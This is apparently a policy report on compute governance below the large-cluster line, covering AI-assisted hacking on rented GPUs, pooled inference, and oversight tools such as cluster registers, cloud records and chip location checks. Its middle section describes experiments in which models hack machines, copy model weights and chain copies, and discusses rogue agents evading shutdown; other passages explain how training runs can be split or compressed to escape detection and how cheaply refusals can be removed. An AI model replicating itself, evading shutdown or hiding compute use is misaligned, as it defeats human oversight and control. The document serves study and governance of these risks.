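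*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the effects of extra spending on attack and defence. On Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points when it could spend more than 80 cents per challenge, and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because it solved most of the challenges within its reach for less than 80 cents. On a defensive test in which agents search security records for traces of an intrusion, extra spending made no meaningful difference. Agents often kept searching after they had missed the detail that mattered.

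Two tests are too few to show that cheap inference favours attackers in general, but it plausibly could, because attackers can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, while defenders who overlook a clue may never find out. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, answering Humanity's Last Exam questions repeatedly raised the model's score by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points without it.

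Scattered servers also make it easy to run many attempts side by side. In the same experiments, this helped least on tasks where a model works step by step in a lasting environment, such as a software project. Hacking a network is a task of that kind, so one long attempt may be a better use of the tokens than twenty short ones, though separate servers can handle either.

### Pooling machines that are too small

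A single gaming card cannot hold Kimi K2, but several owners can split a model between their machines. The Petals network divides a model's layers among its participants, as SWARM does for training. It generates up to 6 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to 4 with the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, both released in 2023.

Mesh LLM is a newer project along the same lines. According to McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, it runs a request on the user's own machine if possible, and otherwise sends it to another participant who already has the model loaded. It splits a model by layers only if the model is too big for any one machine. The largest model in its catalogue has 235 billion parameters. McKelvey was writing for the company behind the project's networking software, and gives no speeds.

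Petals is slow mainly because of network delay. A model must finish each token before starting the next, and in a split model every token passes through all the machines in order. With ten machines and 30 milliseconds for each transfer, a conversation can't go faster than about three tokens a second, however fast the GPUs are. Bandwidth is less of a problem. Inference sends data through the model in only one direction, so a 60-megabit home upload could carry around 460 tokens a second for a model as wide as Covenant-72B, twice as many as in training. A pool could therefore serve many conversations at once, but each would be slow.

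At 6 tokens a second, the 50-million-token hacking attempt would take about 96 days, even if the pool could keep up that speed with a much larger model and a long text. Somebody who can pay $22 an hour for a server has little reason to use a pool. Pools matter more to people who can't rent a server, or who don't want a cloud company to know that they have one.

### Attacks with open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software that connects a model to hacking tools and lets it work through a target by itself. Developers designed this software for security tests, but attackers combined it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The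 tool getting the most attention, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The tools made these attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the NCSC thought they gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. It also found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The harm came from running many copies of moderately skilled models, none of which needed to be at the frontier.

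Three weeks earlier, officials were still predicting a rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that companies were using AI to find and fix software flaws much faster, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses that organisations have left open, rather than newly discovered flaws.

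It is unclear how much of this activity ran on GPUs that attackers had rented themselves. The NCSC gave no breakdown, and there seems to be no public count. An attacker who used an open model may not have rented any GPUs, because many companies host open models and charge by the token. Resold access also runs on someone else's servers.

Cost probably pushes small attackers towards paying a model provider for access instead of renting a server. A rented server costs $22 an hour however much work it does. With 50 agents writing constantly, a million tokens of output cost about $5.60. A single agent would run faster than each of the 50, but at 100 tokens a second, a million tokens would still cost about $61. Renting makes more sense for somebody who can keep dozens of agents busy, wants a version of the model that never refuses, or needs to hide the work from a model provider.

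If most attacks run through paid accounts, small GPU lots matter less at present than the companies and resellers that supply the access, which can look for abuse and close accounts. But an attacker who loses an account can download the same open model and run it on a rented server with the same attack software, so small lots will matter more as providers get better at policing their customers.

### Agents that obtain their own computing power

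In the attacks the NCSC describes, people supply the tools and the access. In 2024, METR used the term "rogue replication" for a different threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without a person in charge. Such an agent would need a copy of the model's weights, hardware to run them on, and a way to keep running when people tried to stop it.

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, separately tests the skills needed for self-replication, with 20 kinds of task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten tries, was more likely than not to succeed at 15 of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best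 at obtaining money and computing power, in simplified versions of tasks such as passing an identity check or buying time from a cloud provider. They did worse at installing themselves on new hardware and keeping access to it.

AISI judged in late 2025 that models were unlikely to manage all this in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence unnoticed. It had also seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". The review compares RepliBench, which it counts as evidence against the ability, with a study that points the other way. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles. But the review covers only models available by mid-2025,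 and later experiments have gone further.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed models to break into another machine and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. Excluding refusals, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model running on one A100 succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Both Claude models were copying another model's weights because they had no access to their own.

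In a longer test, given a single instruction, the 27-billion-parameter model produced a chain of working copies on three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers rented the four single-GPU machines from three cloud providers. The smallest lots of GPU capacity on the market are therefore enough to run copies of a model this small.

However, the researchers had made the task easy. Each target had one simple weakness, no defences and a suitable GPU. The model was also following instructions, so the experiment measured its ability to replicate rather than its inclination to. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. That result is hard to compare with AISI's finding because the scenario may have pushed the models towards copying themselves.

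Leading developers no longer treat this ability as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 and removed it in 2026 from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards. OpenAI now lists it as a research topic, and it doesn't affect whether a model can be released.

An agent that rents its hardware legally also has to pay for it. At the prices above, a server costs $528 a day, so each of the 50 agents running on it would have to earn about $10.60 a day to stay online. Honest work might not earn much more than that. Anyone can rent the same hardware and run the same open model, so customers have no reason to pay a rogue agent much above cost. To grow quickly, a population of such agents would probably need a better model than its competitors have, money from crime, or hardware it had broken into.

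Some of that hardware might not include GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

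Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. The number of copies might then double every few days. At one doubling every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month, and growth would stop once no vulnerable devices were left. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems, and self-copying programs are an old problem. The main difference is that a model could work out how to use a device that the model's makers had never seen.

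Limits on GPU ownership would not affect a replicator of this kind. For now, it would also be much less capable than a model that needs a server. The models that can complete the sequence are too large for a television box, and the ones that fit still make too many mistakes.

### Closed weights and the number of GPUs

The best closed models run on their developers' servers or on those of large cloud partners, and the developer can cut off a customer or a runaway agent. People with scattered GPUs have to make do with weaker models, such as Kimi K3, which completed AISI's simulated network attack in only one attempt out of ten. Repetition could make up for some of this weakness. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

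1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

In practice the chance is probably lower. A model that lacks a skill tends to fail at the same point every time, and a defender may notice the first few attempts, especially if the tools are as noisy as those the NCSC described.

Keeping a model's weights closed also protects people only until the weights get out or an open model catches up. A thief could run a stolen frontier model on the same small servers as an open model of similar size, and the developer could not switch it off.

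Small lots of GPUs are less of a concern for harms that require enormous numbers of agents. On the same assumptions, a million agents would need 160,000 H100s and cost about $320 million a month. If each agent had to keep 130,000 tokens in context, they would need five times as many GPUs. Small owners couldn't supply that many on their own, so the buyer would also have to use the large clouds, where the demand would be conspicuous.

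Most of the harms people fear from AI need far fewer. Two servers can run a hundred agents for about $32,000 a month, which is enough for a sustained campaign against a few chosen organisations. Help with a biological weapon might take only one long conversation. For that, GPUs beyond the one server that holds the model hardly matter.

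## What oversight can see below the large-cluster line

A government that wants to supervise small lots of GPUs has to know who holds them, or at least what people do with them. The European and Californian laws provide little of this information, because they attach duties to models and rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Regulators could learn more from rules on clusters, but how much more depends on the size below which a cluster's owner is exempt.

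### Two lines for reporting clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set a very high threshold for reporting clusters. Companies had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast links between chips. Ansari gives the minimum link speed as 100 gigabits per second, while Rahman, who treats the order together with a draft rule for implementing it, gives 300.

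The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster a third of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, and its owner would not have had to report the hardware. The order partly made up for this by separately requiring developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A small cloud company with 1,000 H100s had about 1% of the capacity covered by the cluster rule.

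The order also counted only chips with fast links between them, so a developer using low-communication training could have spread one run over several clusters without having to report any of them.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and allow it to be monitored. That threshold is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 6,300 times lower than the American one. A register at this level would include nearly every cluster useful for serious AI work. But it would omit smaller groups of GPUs, and authorities would need some other way to discover that one developer controlled many of them.

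In a simulation published in May 2026, Rahman estimates that the hardware needed to cross 10^25 FLOP using small sites would cost about $31 million, and that crossing 10^26 would take $3.8 billion. The resulting models would be worse than those trained on a single cluster. The estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the 10^26 figure is much less certain. Rahman expects auditors to notice private purchases on that scale, at least in market economies.

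### Detecting a job split among providers

A developer who rents GPUs leaves records with each cloud company. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) ask whether those records could expose compute structuring, the splitting of a job so that each part stays below a threshold. They compare it to breaking up a bank transfer into amounts too small for the bank to report.

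Cloud companies already collect most of the information the method requires, because they use it for billing and maintenance. They know what hardware a customer reserved and for how long, how much data moved between the machines, how much entered or left the cluster, and how much power the job used. Some also record how busy each chip was. The companies don't normally inspect the customer's code or data, and the method doesn't require them to.

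The proposed method has four steps:

1. The provider compares each job's total operations, speed and internal link bandwidth with set thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above any one of them counts as possible training.
2. For each customer, the system adds up the possible training jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
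4. If a total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, the regulator inspects the customer.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining individual jobs of 10^24 or more, to detect the parts of a larger run. In the earlier example of nine lots of 500 H100s rented for a hundred days, each lot performs about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the European threshold, but the total is about 1.6 × 10^25, which is above it. A regulator with all nine companies' records could find the run by adding the nine figures, but each company would see only a customer well below the threshold.

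Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible. They argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. Dividing the job over time doesn't hide it, because the system adds the parts together, and copies trained side by side have to exchange updates. The reasoning is sound, but they did not test the method on real cloud records or show how many innocent customers the system would flag.

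Ansari cites experiments in which classifiers using signals such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers trying to mislead them, and their accuracy falls when a job is spread over several providers. Even a perfect classifier would also flag every legitimate training job, so inspectors would still have to work out which jobs belonged together.

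The method's assumptions fit large clouds much better than small ones. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and that all of them check their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They accept false alarms partly because so few companies would be involved. Applying the method to hundreds of small clouds would produce many more alarms. On a peer marketplace, the owner of a machine may not keep the necessary records.

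If providers share no records, most of the method stops working. A single provider can still add up a customer's jobs and notice regular transfers to an outside address, but it can't tell how much computing happens at the other end. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacles to sharing are political, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure, though companies could start sharing voluntarily.

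Better compression has also weakened the signal. Seferis and Fist considered methods that cut traffic by a factor of 500 to 1,000 and argued that the remainder would still stand out. Covenant-72B cut traffic about 4,400-fold by combining compression with infrequent exchanges. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, that would reduce what each copy sends from about 630 petabytes to 140 terabytes. A provider could set its threshold low enough to catch this, but it would then flag more customers who are only moving large files. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if copies could train while exchanging almost no data, in which case regulators might need checks built into the chips.

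Identity checks are the part of the scheme closest to becoming law. The 2023 order required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a June bill that would require these companies to find out whether certain foreign entities were training models in American data centres. The bill is meant to enforce export controls, so it would do little about an American customer with nine contracts. Ansari describes a broader proposal by Egan and Heim that would have providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold.

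### Tracking the chips

Cloud records don't cover people who own their GPUs. A chip register would, if manufacturers and owners had to record every sale, transfer and disposal. Rahman considers a register one of the best countermeasures because scattered training is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and it is harder to keep them all off the register.

A register is only as good as its entries, so several proposals add location checks. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

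distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

A chip that answers a server's query within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, and one that answers within 1 millisecond must be within 150 kilometres. The H100 already has a secure component that could sign the answers. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

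Location checks are precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not to identify a building. Rahman argues that checking enough chips would rule out illicit scattered training, since authorities could find each site or investigate chips that stopped responding. That seems too strong, because sites in one country can all report their true locations while working on the same model. Authorities would also need accurate ownership records and a reason to look. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for these checks and will remain in service for years.

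Congress has considered location checks mainly as a way to stop smuggling. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote that the act was still being negotiated as part of that bill in mid-November. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be a location check or a periodic audit. It also allows, but doesn't require, the department to record every exported chip's location and user. The requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so regulators would learn nothing from it about a small American cloud.

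Chips could in principle report what they do as well as where they are. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and software can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

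Another proposal would limit communication between chips outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. This would prevent ordinary training across groups, but it might not affect low-communication methods such as Streaming DiLoCo, which needed only 1 to 5 gigabits per second in simulations.

### Informants and inspectors

Employees can report things that chips and cloud records don't show. Rahman argues that training across hundreds of sites takes many more people than running one data centre, and that any of them might talk. The model for encouraging such reports is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

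The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for breaches of export controls. *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026) gives the same range for the Act's rewards. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, and Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. It then went to the House, where a committee had approved a companion bill on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). It is unclear whether the House has voted since.

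Even if it becomes law, the act will reward people for reporting illegal exports, not undisclosed training runs. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for training runs, but that would need a law with penalties large enough to fund the rewards. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, so an informant on the same terms would get at most $300,000, which might not be enough for a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

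The argument about staff numbers also applies best to a developer who buys and installs machines at many sites. If the developer rents from established cloud providers, the providers' technicians do most of the physical work and usually have no reason to know what the customer is training. The developer's own researchers do know, but a scattered run may need no more of them than a run in one place. Rahman expects rewards to work well against private groups but poorly against governments, whose employees are harder for a foreign programme to reach or protect.

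Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Inspecting AI hardware needs no new technology, but Ansari notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act would give an owner time to move equipment before the inspectors arrived.

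Inspectors also need to know where to go, so they are most useful after a register, an informant or a purchase record has led them to a site. Even then, they may find only GPUs doing something that looks ordinary. Rahman acknowledges that a regulator might find one site and still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. But evidence from one site can lead investigators to the others, which is why Rahman wants inspections coordinated across a suspected network.

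### Counting memory as well as speed

Rahman's most specific amendment to the treaty would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its speed is below the line. The limit is meant to stop owners from avoiding registration by using slower chips with more memory.

In the simulation, the memory limit raises the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. It also requires about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which gives informants and inspectors more chances to expose the run. A determined government could still afford this, so the limit is mainly a way to make other measures more effective.

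Rahman expects the limit to be a minor burden, because an ordinary server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. That reasoning doesn't hold for the H100's successor, the B200. A standard server with eight B200s amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents, which is above the treaty's original line, so a university department that buys one would have to register it as a cluster.

### The cost of a low line

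No one seems to have published a count of the universities, companies and individuals with more than 16 H100-equivalents. If 2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in small clusters averaging 200 each, there would be 2,000 such clusters. If the average were 50, there would be 8,000. Both the share and the averages are guesses, but a register of everyone above 16 would probably have thousands of entries, while the line in the 2023 order affected only the largest sites. At 18 inspections a year, visiting 2,000 clusters once would take about 111 years.

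The low line would cover almost any cloud company that rents out data-centre GPUs, along with many AI start-ups and universities that own a few hundred chips. It would cover hardly any individuals. At the prices in Rahman's paper, sixteen H100s with their servers and networking cost about $800,000, and matching their speed with gaming cards would take almost a hundred RTX 4090s.

A fixed line will gradually cover smaller owners. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows 37% a year. At that rate, the cost of a cluster at the line would fall by 90%, to about $80,000, in a little over seven years. Unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed this down, a regulator would have to choose between raising the line as hardware improves and supervising ever more ordinary buyers.

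How intrusive registration is depends on what it requires. Giving the owner's name, the address and the number of chips would be a minor nuisance. Monitoring is more intrusive, because records of when a laboratory trains models, and how large they are, can reveal its plans before it publishes anything. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could share records under customer codes instead of names. This would protect customers from competing providers, but someone would have to keep the key linking codes to names, and in a small field customers may still be easy to identify.

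Monitoring could also interfere with one of the more useful purposes of small clusters. Kryś and colleagues point out that an owner of sensitive data can help train a model without sending the data anywhere. A hospital might keep its own GPUs for this reason, and an inspector with access to them could weaken the data's protection.

The rules would burden small organizations more than large companies. A large cloud provider already has lawyers and compliance staff, while a research group might have one person who looks after its servers. If registration took several weeks of that person's time, some groups would give up their own hardware and rent from a large provider. This would make their work easier to supervise, but it would also concentrate computing power in the companies that already have most of it.

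### Accounting inside AI companies

On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies account for how they use their computing power, so that outsiders could check whether a company had really slowed its research on more capable models. Cluster rules show how many chips somebody has, but not how they are used.

Each company would log every job in GPU-hours, along with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. It would convert the totals to a common unit and sort them into categories such as serving customers, checking for misuse, and research that improves capabilities. In the paper's example, a company that hasn't slowed down uses about two-thirds of its compute for capabilities research. After a slowdown, that share is 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

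The company might publish the result every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Each report would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a mislabelled project used 5% of the compute in that category, its chance of appearing in a given report would be

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

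A project using 1% would have a 26% chance of appearing in any one report but would almost certainly appear within a year. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the company's description, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is hard to define.

They don't consider the basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown when companies have a lot to gain by cheating. With further auditing measures, they think the error could fall to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the uncertainty for Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have been at least 60,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as it takes to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a hundred days.

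The proposal leaves out most of the risks from fragmented capacity. It applies to AI companies and would start with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, which only the larger developers have to publish. Someone who rents one server to run a modified open-weight model has no accounts to audit, and neither does a criminal group or a new developer that no regulator knows about.

Small clouds matter to the proposal in one respect. Dean and Larsen are especially worried that a company might move capabilities research to outside computing power that doesn't appear in its accounts. An auditor could check for this by asking cloud companies what they had sold to the company, but would have to ask the small ones as well as the large ones.

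### What reaches fine-tuning and inference

Most of these tools address large training runs, although much of the danger from small lots comes later. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. That share has since fallen. The tools differ in how well they cover each stage:

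| Tool | Pre-training on small lots | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second | No | No | No |
| Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | Records the larger lots | Large jobs only | Large deployments only |
| Pooled cloud records | Yes, if all providers take part | Large jobs only | Show who rents GPUs, but often not why |
| Chip register with location checks | Shows who has the chips | Same | Same |
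| Whistleblower rewards | If the run breaks a law | If the job breaks a law | If the use breaks a law |
| Short-notice inspections | Once there is a suspect site | Same | Same |
| Memory limit | Raises the cost | Raises the cost of changing every parameter | Covers only the largest models |
| Dean and Larsen's accounts | At AI companies only | At AI companies only | At AI companies only |

Whether oversight can detect fine-tuning depends on the size of the job. The treaty would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, which is about 69,000 H100-hours, or $190,000 at small-lot rental prices. OpenAI's study of a seven-figure attack on an open-weight model concerned jobs around that size or larger, which pooled cloud records could plausibly reveal. But removing the refusals of a model like Kimi K2 takes around 2 × 10^18 FLOP, 50,000 times less than the treaty's threshold. A threshold low enough to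 cover that would also cover almost every student project.

Seferis and Fist recognise that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but treat this mostly as a future problem. They say that existing models are arguably safe, and that if danger appears only with a hundred times more compute, starting from an existing model saves an attacker very little of it. They wrote this when Llama 3 was a leading open-weight model. Their argument is less reassuring now that anyone can download a model as skilled at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

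Inference is even harder to recognise from cloud records. The method for detecting split jobs looks for clusters that exchange large amounts of data, which separate copies of a model don't do. A hundred servers running a hundred copies can look like a hundred unrelated rentals, unless identity checks show that the same customer is renting them. Registration wouldn't help with a single H100 server either, because the treaty would allow twice its computing speed without registration.

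The memory limit would cover one case that the speed limit misses. Even a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 is slightly too large for the 1,280 GB that Rahman would allow, so anyone running one on their own hardware would have to register, however slow their chips were. Kimi K2 would remain well below the limit.

Some rules for AI companies even treat inference as the safe use of a chip. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause could work by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. They couldn't train better models, and their staff could still watch for misuse. No one watches for misuse on a privately rented server unless the cloud company does.

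Cloud companies can already suspend a customer, and Ansari rates this as ready for use. Suspension works after harm or suspicion, for instance when a victim traces an attack to a rented server. If the company has checked the customer's identity, investigators also have a name and can ask other providers about the same person. Identity checks would therefore be useful at small clouds even without a compute threshold. To help against attacks run from one server, they would have to apply to anyone who rents one, including students and small start-ups. They would not cover privately owned machines.
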